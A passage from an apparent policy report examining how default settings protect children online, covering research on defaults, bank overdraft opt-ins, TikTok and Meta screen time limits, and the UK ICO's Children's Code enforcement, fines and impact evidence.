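Suppose a company follows the EPIC bill and switches off the personalised feed for all of its million users. The last section considered what would happen if 200,000 of them asked for it back, and if 900,000 did. The real number depends on how strongly defaults influence people and how hard the company tries to get users to switch the feed back on. Most research on defaults concerns decisions such as saving for retirement, donating organs or buying a product, so applying it to a teenager's app settings requires some extrapolation.

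### Why people leave settings alone

A 14-year-old whose location setting is off by default may leave it off for three reasons. Changing it takes effort, because she has to know the setting exists, find it and make a decision. She may also assume that whoever chose the setting thinks it is best for her. And she may treat the privacy she already has as her baseline, so that giving some up feels like a loss, and people tend to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these three channels ease, endorsement and endowment.

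A default does very little when people have to decide on the spot, can switch at no cost and have no reason to read the default as advice. In *When Nudges Fail*, the law professor Lauren Willis (2013) describes an experiment on annuities that met these conditions. Marking one option as the default had little or no effect on what people chose.

Time pressure also affects how well defaults work. Across four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), a default that favoured the desired option helped more when people had to decide quickly. When they had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. If the result carries over to app settings, a child rushing through sign-up should be more likely to keep the default, but designs that make teenagers stop and think, which the ICO prefers, would weaken its effect.

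### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-in choice, where people had to ask for an option, with an opt-out choice, where they got it unless they refused. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher with opt-out (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people chose yes or no, the average difference was 27 percentage points. So if 40% of people would ask for a feature, about 67% would keep it if it were already on.

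The results varied widely around that average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 datasets and no significant effect in ten, and it backfired in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Effects were larger for consumer choices and probably smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger where trained raters judged that people would see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The raters' scores for how easy it was to switch did not predict the size of the effect, but few of the experiments made switching hard, as governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement.

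The measured effect of a default also depends on what researchers compare it with. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ-donation study in which 42% of people agreed to donate when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. Nearly all of the difference came from the opt-in version, which left out people who would have agreed if asked to choose.

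This is a problem for the Code, which lets a company ask a child whether she wants recommendations. A company that asks every child at sign-up has replaced the default with a choice. If children behaved like the people in the organ-donation study, most of the default's effect would disappear, even if the company worded the question neutrally.

### Do published studies exaggerate?

Journals prefer striking results, so experiments that find no effect often go unpublished, and the average published effect is too large. This publication bias is a serious problem in research on nudges. Behavioral scientists use that term more broadly than the Code does, to include defaults.

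In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. Two replies corrected that average for publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) put it at 0.04. Szászi and colleagues put it at about zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate measures that use behavioral techniques without financial incentives.

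DellaVigna and Linos, in *RCTs to scale*, avoided selective publication by collecting every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that tested nudges for public bodies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap, or roughly five points, to selective publication made worse by small samples.

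These corrections apply to nudges as a whole, and defaults may well be stronger than most. One of the two nudge units mainly helped cities reword letters and emails, a much weaker intervention than changing what happens when people do nothing. Data Colada objected to averaging such different techniques. Maier and colleagues partly agree, writing in a passage PsyPost quotes that "some nudges might be effective" even when the evidence is against an average effect.

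Defaults also have large effects outside the laboratory. In the best-known case, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Willis cites another study in which automatic enrolment nearly doubled participation, to over 85%.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their sample for publication bias and found, oddly, that studies with larger effects seemed to be missing. Adjusting for the missing studies raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another strong effect, but they urge caution. The check assumes that unbiased results would scatter evenly around an average, which is hard to rely on when studies differ this much. The 27-point figure is probably best read as what a default can do in favourable conditions, and it is a poor forecast for any particular setting.

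### When a company profits from moving people

Automatic enrolment operates in favourable conditions because employers, pension providers and most employees all gain when more people save. Willis argues that defaults fail when a company makes money from people leaving them. Her main example is an overdraft rule that American regulators explicitly modelled on the retirement research.

Before 2010, most American banks let customers overdraw with a debit card and charged a fee each time. In a 2006 sample, the median debit-card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. A customer who repaid such an overdraft after a week was in effect borrowing at about 7,000% a year. The 14% of customers who overdrew most often paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

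Under the new rule, a bank could not charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals or one-off card payments unless the customer had actively agreed to overdraft cover. The bank had to explain the cover in a separate notice and offer the same account terms to customers who declined. The regulators expected most people to do nothing and so avoid the fees.

The banks then worked on each of the reasons people have for staying with a default. To remove the effort, they sent prepaid reply cards and let customers agree to overdraft cover by pressing a button on a cash machine. New customers had to tick one box to accept the cover or another to decline it, so they had to make a choice instead of staying with a default. One bank presented the default as a loss, with marketing that read "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Several advertised that most of their customers preferred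 to have the cover.

They also kept asking, and in one survey almost half of the people who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent said they had agreed partly to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed.

By the end of 2010, customers at a group of large banks had agreed to overdraft coverage on only 15% of accounts, but the default seemed weaker among those who overdrew most. Of the heaviest overdrafters, 45% had agreed, rising to 66% at the banks with the most sign-ups. By 2012, some of the large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, according to one estimate.

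Willis warns that the sources differ widely, and that agreeing to overdraft cover does not prove a customer was worse off. Still, over 75% of overdrafters in a 2012 poll said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. More than half of those who had paid a fee on a card payment or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever agreed to the cover. Most customers, who rarely or never overdrew, kept the default, but it failed many of the people it was meant to protect. A regulator who counted only how many children kept their default settings could miss a similar failure if the children who spend the most time on an app were also the most likely to change those settings.

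### What makes a default hold

According to Willis, a default is likely to fail when four conditions are present:

- a company opposes it strongly enough to spend money on moving people;
- the company can reach people when they are able to switch;
- people find the choice confusing;
- people have no clear preference to begin with.

Confusion and weak preferences normally make people stick with a default, but they also make people easier to persuade when a company wants them to switch. The company's incentives therefore matter most. Drivers in Washington State pay $5 towards the state's parks when they register a car unless they decline, and Willis expects that default to hold because nobody involved gains from talking them out of it.

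Regulators can also change the incentives. Credit card companies, like banks, needed customers' consent before charging a fee for going over a limit. But another rule capped the card companies' fees at about $35 a month, and most decided that persuading people to agree wasn't worth the cost. Willis concludes that when a motivated company opposes a default, the default needs support from rules that limit what the company can gain. She also considers restricting how companies present the choice, but thinks American protections for commercial speech leave little room for that.

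All four conditions hold when the video app from the earlier sections offers a 14-year-old recommendations. The app earns more the longer she watches, it can prompt her to accept them whenever she opens it, and she may not understand how it uses her data or have a settled view about that use. The Code's standard on nudge techniques would rule out the banks' misleading wording, but it is unclear whether it would rule out their repeated requests.

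The default against sharing a child's data with other companies will probably be stronger. Under the Code, the app needs a compelling reason to share the data even if the child agrees, so it has less to gain from asking. The cap on credit card fees works in much the same way.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily screen time limit for users under 18. The limit was a prompt that they could dismiss. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), the prompt said that they had spent an hour on the app and could enter the passcode 1234 to continue. Its only button was large, red and labelled "Return to TikTok". After they entered the code, no further prompt appeared that day. Teenagers could also delay the prompt until as late as two hours, or turn it off.

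TikTok tested the prompts and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. The figures became public by accident in October 2024, when Kentucky's attorney general filed a lawsuit with faulty redactions and Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but the Associated Press (*TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*) and Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024, *States probed TikTok for years*) had seen the material and report the same numbers. The Massachusetts complaint describes the test as an A/B experiment, which compares users who get a feature with users who don't, but the minutes of use are blacked out in that document.

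The average includes teenagers who spent less than an hour on the app and never saw the prompt, so the effect on those who did see it may have been larger. The average also doesn't show how many teenagers turned the prompt off and how many just typed 1234. Either way, teenagers' average use remained far above an hour with the default in place.

The states allege that TikTok never meant its time limit to reduce teenagers' use by much. According to the Associated Press, the company's first measure of success for the feature was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and it planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall would still have left average use at about 98 minutes a day. Massachusetts says TikTok rejected a passcode that users would choose themselves because it would create too much "friction". TikTok replied that the Kentucky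 complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

TikTok's opt-in tools seem to have done no better. Massachusetts says the company found no statistically significant fall in use among people who signed up for weekly screen time updates. TikTok's internal research also found that families did not use its parental controls because they didn't know about them. Turning a protection on by default can get people to use it, but that helps only if the protection works.

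### Limits that are harder to dismiss

Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* that very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminder when they had to turn it on themselves. Meta, which owns Instagram, has turned it on by default for teenagers since launching separate teen accounts in 2024, but they can swipe the reminder away. The number of teenagers who have it on is therefore weak evidence of whether it shortens their sessions.

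Meta agreed to stricter limits in August 2026, when it settled a lawsuit by most American states. Under-18s in those states will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook unless a parent lets them turn the limit off. They will also be blocked by default between midnight and 6 a.m. The ICO had considered a similar parental lock for the Code and rejected it. How well Meta's daily limit holds will depend partly on parents, and the ICO's survey in Britain found that some parents help their children get past age limits.

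The settlement leaves the recommended feed and autoplay on by default, according to Ortutay and Grantham-Philips. Teenagers can turn both off, and Meta promises in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) to remind them periodically that they can choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Willis's argument suggests that few will change these settings, since the defaults serve the company's interests.

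An independent auditor will regularly assess whether the new features work, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*. The two-hour limit should be a much better test of a screen time default than TikTok's prompt, because teenagers cannot dismiss it on their own. But Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If the auditor measures only time spent on Instagram and Facebook, the limit could appear to work even if teenagers spend as long on their phones as before.

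## What has the UK regulator enforced?

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has persuaded companies to change children's settings mostly by asking them to. It has also fined three companies over children's data: TikTok in 2023, and Reddit and the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur in 2026. None of these fines was for leaving on a setting that should have been off.

### The TikTok fine

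On 4 April 2023, the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million. It found that TikTok had used the data of children under 13 without a parent's consent and had not explained its data use clearly. TikTok relied on self-declared ages to keep these children out. The ICO estimated that around 1.75 million under-13s used the app in the UK in 2020, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

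According to the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), the ICO's findings covered conduct from May 2018 to July 2020. That period ended five weeks before the Code came into force, so the case did not test the Code.

TikTok appealed, and two tribunals in turn considered whether the ICO had the power to issue the fine. Under section 156 of the Data Protection Act, the ICO needs a court's permission before it fines a company for processing data "for the special purposes", meaning journalism and academic, artistic or literary work. TikTok argued that it delivered videos to its users for artistic purposes. Its expert witness, an Oxford philosopher of art, reviewed the 100 most-viewed videos of the period and judged a little under half to be art.

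The Upper Tribunal focused on the purpose of TikTok's processing and declined to decide what art is. TikTok's own witness had accepted that the recommendation system has no concept of artistic expression. The system sends each video to the people it predicts will engage with it, whether or not the video is art, so even when it delivers art, it does not do so for an artistic purpose. TikTok also argued that tighter age checks might put off users who are old enough to join, depriving them of their freedom of expression. The judges replied that the law has to balance that freedom against other rights, including children's data rights.

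TikTok could still have contested whether it had broken the law, but it dropped the appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay, nearly three and a half years after the fine. No tribunal therefore ruled on the ICO's findings. The judgment may still help the ICO in later cases. The judges said TikTok had made an "operational and commercial choice" not to check the ages users gave. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Creative differences*, reads this as support for the ICO's view that an age limit in a company's terms is not enough. The ICO called the ruling an important precedent for online platforms, according to *TikTok ruling on child-privacy fine sets precedent for online platforms* (Howse, 2026).

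### Changes the ICO won by asking

Some companies changed their services before they had to conform to the Code. Facebook and Instagram, for example, began using only age and location to target adverts at under-18s, according to the ICO's *Protecting children's privacy online*.

In April 2024, the ICO began a more systematic effort, the Children's Code strategy, which it planned to run for two years. Its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024) covers five subjects: private profiles, location, targeted adverts, recommendations and the data of under-13s. The ICO reviewed 32 social media and video-sharing platforms and approached those that worried it most. It had questions about 12 platforms' privacy settings. Thirteen of the 32 let children share their location, but most of the platforms the ICO approached already had precise location sharing off by default.

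The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (December 2025) gives the results for each platform and restates the main changes from the March update. The table adds the changes to Snapchat and Instagram that MLex reported in August 2026. A dash means the ICO reported no result for that subject.

| Platform | Privacy settings | Location sharing | Targeted adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, Hoop, Twitch | Changed | – | – |
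| Viber | Changed | – | Turned off personalised adverts for under-18s |
| X | – | Changed | Stopped showing adverts to children |
| BeReal, Sendit | – | Changed | – |
| Soda | Satisfied the ICO | Changed | Satisfied the ICO |
| Vimeo, Wizz App | Satisfied the ICO | – | Satisfied the ICO |
| Vero | Partly changed | Satisfied the ICO | – |
| WeAre8 | Partly changed | – | Changes under way |
| BeFriend | Became adults-only | Stopped nudging users to share precise location | Became adults-only |
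| Flickr | Became adults-only | Became adults-only | Became adults-only |
| Frog | – | Left the UK | – |
| Triller | Unavailable in the UK | – | Unavailable in the UK |
| Snapchat, Instagram | – | Improved by August 2026 | – |

The changes to privacy settings included private profiles by default, limits on who can see a child's account, and "just-in-time" notices, which explain a use of data when it becomes relevant. The changes to location settings included removing location from profiles by default and restricting precise location on posts. Most of these protections apply by default, so a child does not have to turn them on.

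The ICO's totals make the results look slightly better than they were. The ICO counts ten platforms where it secured improvements to privacy settings or confirmed good practice after March 2025, but its detailed list names only nine. Of those nine, three already had good practice, four made all the changes the ICO had asked for, and two made some of them. So of the 12 platforms whose privacy settings the ICO had questioned, six had changed them for children by December 2025.

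BeFriend and Flickr avoided the question by admitting only adults. That protects children only if the companies keep them out, and the ICO mentions no new age check in describing either change.

In the December update, the ICO said it was finishing its work on default privacy settings, location and adverts because it had significantly reduced the overall risk on the platforms it had identified. It kept talking to Snap and Meta about the maps in Snapchat and Instagram. Its other priorities for 2026 were recommendations, mobile games and children under 13. These included monitoring 17 high-risk platforms that seemed to rely mainly on users declaring their own age.

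### The fine for Imgur

In May 2021, before companies had to conform to the Code, the ICO looked for services that seemed likely to fall short of it. It noticed Imgur, among others, as the eleventh most popular place for British children to watch videos online. The ICO first wrote to Imgur's owner, MediaLab, in August 2024 and opened an investigation that December, according to its *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026). The ICO fined MediaLab £247,590 in February 2026.

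Imgur's terms said that the site was not meant for children under 13, but that they could use it under a parent's supervision. MediaLab did not ask users their age. When the ICO asked, MediaLab said it had removed no underage accounts in the past year.

MediaLab said it relied on users' consent to process their data. Article 8 of the UK GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise consent for a child under 13, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that this has happened. MediaLab had only a pop-up that asked every new account holder to agree to personalised adverts and other uses of data. The ICO therefore found the consent invalid for under-13s. Because no other legal ground applied, MediaLab had processed their data unlawfully, in breach of Articles 5 and 6.

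The other breach was of Article 35, which requires an impact assessment before any high-risk use of data. MediaLab initially told the ICO that it didn't need one. In May 2025 it said it was working on one, but it had not finished by 30 September, when it blocked British users. A month later it sent the ICO an impact assessment, but that one was about the decision to block British users.

In this case, the ICO used the Code to choose which companies to investigate, and then as guidance on what the law required. It cited Standard 2 to show that a company needs an impact assessment even if its service is not aimed at children, and to explain what the assessment should cover. But the legal breach was of Article 35. 5Rights Foundation's *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children’s Code* calls this the first fine under the Code, which is right only in the looser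 sense that the Code guided the ICO's enforcement.

ICO staff also browsed Imgur in April and July 2025 and found potentially harmful material even with the "mature content" setting switched off. The ICO judged that this made the breaches more serious, reasoning that MediaLab had exposed children to the material by processing their data.

The ICO originally proposed a fine of £393,000. It cut the amounts for both breaches by 37%. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026) says the regulator took into account that MediaLab had accepted the provisional findings and promised to fix the problems if it brought Imgur back to the UK.

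MediaLab told the ICO in August 2025 that it planned to withdraw Imgur from the UK because market conditions had made it unviable there. It also stopped looking into age checks, citing the cost and its planned departure. The ICO's *Statement* (2025) calls the withdrawal a commercial decision. British children lost access to Imgur, so the investigation never led to a safer version of it.

### The fine for Reddit

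Later that month, the ICO fined Reddit £14,472,500, more than 58 times MediaLab's fine. According to the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026), the company had breached the same four articles of the UK GDPR as MediaLab. The ICO considers a company's worldwide turnover when it sets a fine, which probably explains much of the difference.

Reddit's terms barred children under 13 altogether, but it had no means of checking ages until July 2025. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, explains why the ICO rejected each legal ground that Reddit might have had for using these children's data:

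- Reddit could not rely on consent, because it had not obtained a parent's authorisation.
- It could not argue that it needed the data to perform a contract, because it did not offer its service to under-13s and so had no contract with them.
- It could not rely on its own "legitimate interests", because the law requires a company to weigh these against the user's interests and gives particular protection to children's.

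A company in this position has almost no lawful way to provide its ordinary service to children under 13, so it has to keep them out. In practice, this turns a law about data into a duty to check ages. Reddit objects that the ICO's interpretation would force it to collect more private information from its users (Figueiredo, 2026, *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m for unlawful processing*). A tribunal may now have to rule on this privacy objection, which is also covered in the section on age checks.

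Reddit allowed teenagers aged 13 to 17 to use its platform, but it did not assess the risks to them until January 2025. It also could not rely on its moderators as a defence because, in the ICO's view, moderation mostly happens after a post appears, so children can see a harmful post until someone removes it.

Reddit now asks new users their age and verifies it before showing them mature material. The ICO objects to the reliance on self-declaration in *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) and says it is keeping the company under review. Reddit appealed to the First-tier Tribunal at the start of April 2026, and the case appears to be still pending.

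### Why has nobody paid a fine over a default?

The ICO had evidence about defaults in both of the 2026 cases. Posts on Imgur were public unless the user hid them, and MediaLab shared its users' data for targeted advertising. Reddit used children's data to choose what appeared in their feeds and tracked what they did on advertisers' websites. The Code's standards on default settings, profiling and data sharing are relevant to all these practices. The ICO could have tried to show a breach of Article 25, the duty to protect data by default, but made no such finding in either case.

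So the fines have punished companies for lacking age checks, a lawful basis and impact assessments, while changes to defaults have come from negotiation. The main qualification is that the ICO also faulted TikTok and Reddit for unclear explanations of their data use. (It had pursued Snap, too, over the impact assessment for its chatbot, but closed that case without a fine.)

Age checks and impact assessments affect defaults indirectly. Age checks determine which users get the child settings. Under Standard 2, an impact assessment should build in compliance with the rest of the Code, so a company that does one properly has to examine its defaults.

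The ICO has not explained why it chose these breaches. They were probably easier to prove, since MediaLab could hardly dispute that it had no age check and no assessment. But many defaults are also easy to check, so ease of proof cannot fully explain the choice. A company can also quickly end a dispute over a default by changing the setting, which gives the ICO less reason to fine it.

Willis's argument about incentives would predict this pattern. A private profile costs a platform fairly little, and several companies agreed to one when the ICO asked. A personalised feed is worth much more, and TikTok went to court when the ICO began to examine its feed.

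These cases have also left the Code's hardest terms undefined. None has produced a ruling on when a company has a "compelling reason" to leave a setting on, or whether a personalised feed can be part of the core service.

### The investigation into TikTok's recommendations

In February 2025, the ICO opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos. It sent TikTok an information notice, a formal demand for information and documents. TikTok appealed, again claiming that it processed the data for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes.

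In December 2025, about ten months into its investigation, the ICO said that it was defending the appeal and that TikTok did not have to provide anything until the case ended. American states have had much better access to TikTok's internal records, such as its test of screen time prompts.

TikTok's argument now looks weak. The Upper Tribunal was ruling on the 2023 fine, which concerned children under 13, but it said its reasoning about artistic purposes applied to how TikTok delivers videos to all users. A system that cannot identify art when it recommends a video to a 12-year-old cannot do so for a 15-year-old either. It is unclear whether TikTok has continued this second appeal since dropping the first.

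The ICO wants to change the rules on appeals. In its *Response to the government consultation*, it says some platforms still dispute its view of the harm that using children's data can cause. It asks for appeals against fines to start in the Upper Tribunal, and for companies to lose their right to a full rehearing on the merits when they challenge an information notice. These changes would speed up cases like TikTok's, but they would also give companies less protection if the ICO demanded more information than it needed.

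Some of the delay in the TikTok case came from the way the First-tier Tribunal handled it. The Upper Tribunal called it "unfortunate" that a challenge to a fine issued in 2023 had reached it only in 2026, and only on a preliminary question. It advised the lower tribunal to be cautious about hearing preliminary questions separately from the rest of a case.

### Is enforcement too weak?

The Imgur fine came more than four years after companies had to conform to the Code, and the charity 5Rights Foundation called it long overdue. The charity also wants the ICO to say more clearly what it has found, what it has asked each company to change, and whether the company has made those changes.

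The last complaint is partly fair. In its December update, the ICO names the platforms and often says whether they made the changes. But it lists four platforms that changed their location settings and gives two examples of the changes without saying which platform made each one. A parent whose child uses BeReal cannot tell from this what changed in the app, and an outside researcher would struggle to check whether the change has lasted.

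The ICO's case for engagement rests largely on speed and reach. It questioned 12 platforms about their privacy settings, and most of them had answered or made changes within 20 months. The fine against TikTok took about twice as long to resolve and was for conduct from years earlier. If the ICO had tried to fine all 12, it would probably have faced several similar appeals at once, while children stayed on the old settings.

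But engagement works best when companies believe they will be penalized for refusing. Until February 2026, the ICO had issued no fines for breaches that took place after the Code came into effect. It has issued two since, and Reddit is contesting the larger one. The threat of penalties has since become more explicit. Digital Watch's *ICO warns major platforms over lack of privacy-friendly age assurance* reports that when six large platforms gave unsatisfactory answers about their age checks in May, the ICO said it was considering formal investigations and sanctions.

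The ICO is again using engagement, this time with mobile game companies. In December 2025, it began a review of ten popular games, covering their default privacy settings, location sharing and targeted adverts. Its early work suggested that some mobile game design features can be especially intrusive. By August 2026, game companies had made early commitments to tighten their privacy protections, according to MLex.

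The ICO extended the whole strategy by six months that August. By then, it had counted close to 5 million child users affected by the improvements. It plans to publish findings on the strategy's impact this winter, according to *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (Howse, 2026).

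## Have platforms changed, and are children safer?

The ICO's count of close to 5 million child users is good evidence that platforms changed their settings. It is weaker evidence that the ICO caused the changes, and almost no evidence about whether children now come to less harm. Researchers have studied all three questions and have had the most success with the first.

### What the companies changed

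The fullest record of platform changes is Steve Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024). Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, reviewed the public announcements of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap from 2017 to early 2024 and logged each change that affected children's privacy or safety. He sorted the changes into four types: defaults, such as private accounts; end-user tools, such as parental controls, which work only after someone finds them and turns them on; information, such as a clearer privacy notice; and support, such as a way to report a bully.

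Wood counted 128 changes, of which 63 applied by default, 37 were tools, 21 were information and seven were support. Meta announced 61 of them. The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes, 25 of them by default. That July, for instance, Instagram began making new accounts private for everyone under 16, or under 18 in some countries.

Wood's follow-up covers 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. Its main results are in 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026).

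| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to early 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Services | Four companies | 70 platforms, including the same four companies' |
| Changes recorded | 128 | 108 |
| Replies to Wood's requests for information | 8 of 50 companies | 5 platforms |
| Largest category at the four companies | Default protections, about half of all changes | End-user tools, led by parental controls |
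| Largest category elsewhere | Not counted | Default protections, particularly age checks |

The two totals are not comparable, because the first covers four companies over seven years and the second covers 70 platforms over about two years. The four companies' shift towards optional tools is more interesting. The charity 5Rights Foundation, in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, accuses them of retreating to these tools while keeping defaults that are risky for children and profitable for companies. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that they had already built most of their default protections and moved on to tools, which are easier to announce and harder to verify.

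This second explanation is partly right. Instagram can make new accounts private only once, and keeping that default adds nothing to the count in later years. Wood counted new changes, not existing protections, so his figures do not show that teenagers on these platforms have fewer default protections than they had in 2023. But the companies still had defaults they could change. Meta's settlement with the American states in August 2026 still leaves autoplay and the recommended feed on for teenagers.

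Tools are also a weaker kind of protection. Wood cites evidence that few families use parental controls and that the controls do not work very well. Teenagers can struggle with their own settings too. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 to complete six privacy and safety tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Most attempts took more effort than the researchers' expert run-through, and dark patterns, meaning interfaces that impair a user's choice, appeared repeatedly. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but the four platforms are among the most popular.

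Both of Wood's studies depend heavily on what companies choose to announce. His team heard privately of some major changes that companies never made public. In the second study, several large platforms said they lacked the resources to answer him. The research centre that published both studies is a joint venture of the London School of Economics (LSE) and 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for the Code. Baroness Kidron co-wrote the foreword to the first study. These ties matter less than they might because Wood listed all 128 changes with links to the announcements, so readers can check them.

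### Did regulation cause the changes?

The dates suggest that the Code had a large effect in 2021. Only 12 of the 63 default changes in Wood's first study came before that year. Another 25 came in 2021, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn, as the Code's transition period was running out. The GDPR had required data protection by default since 2018 without producing a similar burst of changes. The Code seems to have helped by spelling out what this duty meant for a child's account.

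Only five of the companies' announcements mentioned any law, and all five referred to EU laws rather than the Code. Wood points out that companies have little incentive to talk about the benefits of regulation, since that might invite more. The argument that the Code caused the changes therefore rests mostly on timing, but legislators were preparing several laws at once. Snap's changes peaked in 2023, when the EU's Digital Services Act was starting to take effect and the UK passed its Online Safety Act.

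The ICO has tried to measure its own effect more directly. *Children's code strategy* (2025), an interim impact review by its economists, examines the first year of the enforcement programme described in the last section. Forty-five people had worked on the programme, equivalent to about 22 full-time staff. By the end of May 2025, eight of the 32 platforms they had contacted had improved their practices.

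The evidence that the ICO caused these improvements is thin. Staff who worked on the programme were "relatively confident" that it was at least partly responsible for most of them. The economists also interviewed three companies:

- Dailymotion now reminds children not to disclose personal information before they upload a video, and it offers a simpler version of its terms. It said it would have done something without the ICO, but later and differently.
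- X said it would have stopped showing adverts to under-18s anyway. It could not say whether it would also have stopped them sharing their precise location.
- Yubo, a social app, removed adverts for children and improved its documentation. It described the ICO as one influence among several.

Staff are not neutral judges of their own programme, and a company has reason to be polite about a regulator that could investigate it. Dailymotion's account is still fairly persuasive because it is specific. The company said it had not thought of some of the changes, which took a few hours of staff time.

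The ICO's information about the platforms' original practices was also unreliable. Thirteen platforms turned out to have some good practice already, but the ICO had previously rated ten of them amber or red on the same issue. If it had not contacted them, it might later have counted these existing practices as improvements it had caused. The economists describe their findings as early and plan a final review in 2026/27, with outside research if the budget allows.

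The ICO had the least success with recommender systems. It engaged with seven platforms about them, and by the end of May 2025 none had made any changes. It offered two platforms a voluntary audit, and both refused.

### What the ICO's totals count

The same review estimates that the changes affected at least 747,000 children aged three to 17, or 6% of all children of that age in the UK. It also gives a figure of up to 3 million "child users", which the ICO got by adding up the children on each platform, so a child who uses three of the platforms is counted three times.

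The ICO could only give a range for the number of children without knowing how much the platforms' audiences overlap. It therefore published a minimum number of children, which avoids double counting, and a total number of users, which counts a child once for each platform they use. For example, if one platform has 600,000 child users and another has 400,000, the total is a million users. The number of children could be as low as 600,000, if every child on the smaller platform also uses the larger one, or as high as a million, if no child uses both.

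The 3 million also includes about a million users of platforms that were only planning changes. The platforms that had already made changes were used by between 747,000 and 2 million different children. The later total of nearly 5 million again counts child users rather than different children, so it should be compared with 2 or 3 million. Comparing it with 747,000 would make it look as if the programme's reach grew almost sevenfold in little more than a year.

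The ICO also uses "affected" broadly, counting the children who use a platform that changed, whether or not the change made any difference to them. A child who only watches videos on Dailymotion will never see the reminder about uploading, and the company has not tracked how many users have seen it. The ICO says it has no evidence yet of how children are experiencing the changes.

### Do the protections work?

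A company can announce a protection that does very little, as TikTok's 60-minute prompt showed. The most detailed independent test of such protections covers Instagram's Teen Accounts. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, ran a first round of tests in March 2025 and repeated them that summer with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The researchers published the results with three campaign groups in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

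The testers borrowed a method from computer security. They set up accounts for invented teenagers and left the default settings in place, as would happen if a parent handed a child a new phone. They created other accounts to pose as supervising parents and as adults or teenagers with bad intentions. For each safety feature, they wrote a scenario, such as an adult stranger trying to message a teenager, and checked whether the feature worked. They tested the accounts when new and again after two weeks.

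The testers covered 47 of the 53 safety features listed on Meta's website. They rated 30 red, meaning the feature was ineffective or no longer available, and nine yellow, meaning it reduced harm but had notable limitations. The other eight worked as advertised with no limitations.

The Associated Press' *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises* reports that Instagram recommended adult strangers, sexual content and material about self-harm to the teenage accounts. Meta called the findings "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said that teenagers in the protected accounts had seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

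Meta also objected that the testers had judged features by their own expectations, not by what Meta had promised. In one test, a message urging a teenager to kill herself went from one teen account to another without a warning. Meta replied that its filter for offensive words was meant only for message requests, not for all messages. That is a fair answer to the charge that the filter is broken, but the filter still doesn't protect a teenager from a bully who is already among her contacts.

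The 30 features rated red, 64% of the total, include some that Meta had withdrawn, so 64% is not the failure rate of the protections that teenagers actually have. The list also mixes defaults with tools that a user has to switch on. Test accounts can show that a protection fails in a particular scenario, but not how often real teenagers encounter that scenario. Meta could well be right that its users see less sensitive content than before, even if the testers saw plenty of it. Outsiders can't check this without Meta's data, and the company's reply contained no figures.

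### What audits of TikTok have found

In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested TikTok in a similar way, using automated accounts that posed as users of different ages. They classified more than 7,000 videos as harmful or not. Their preliminary results showed minimal differences between the videos shown to youth and adult accounts.

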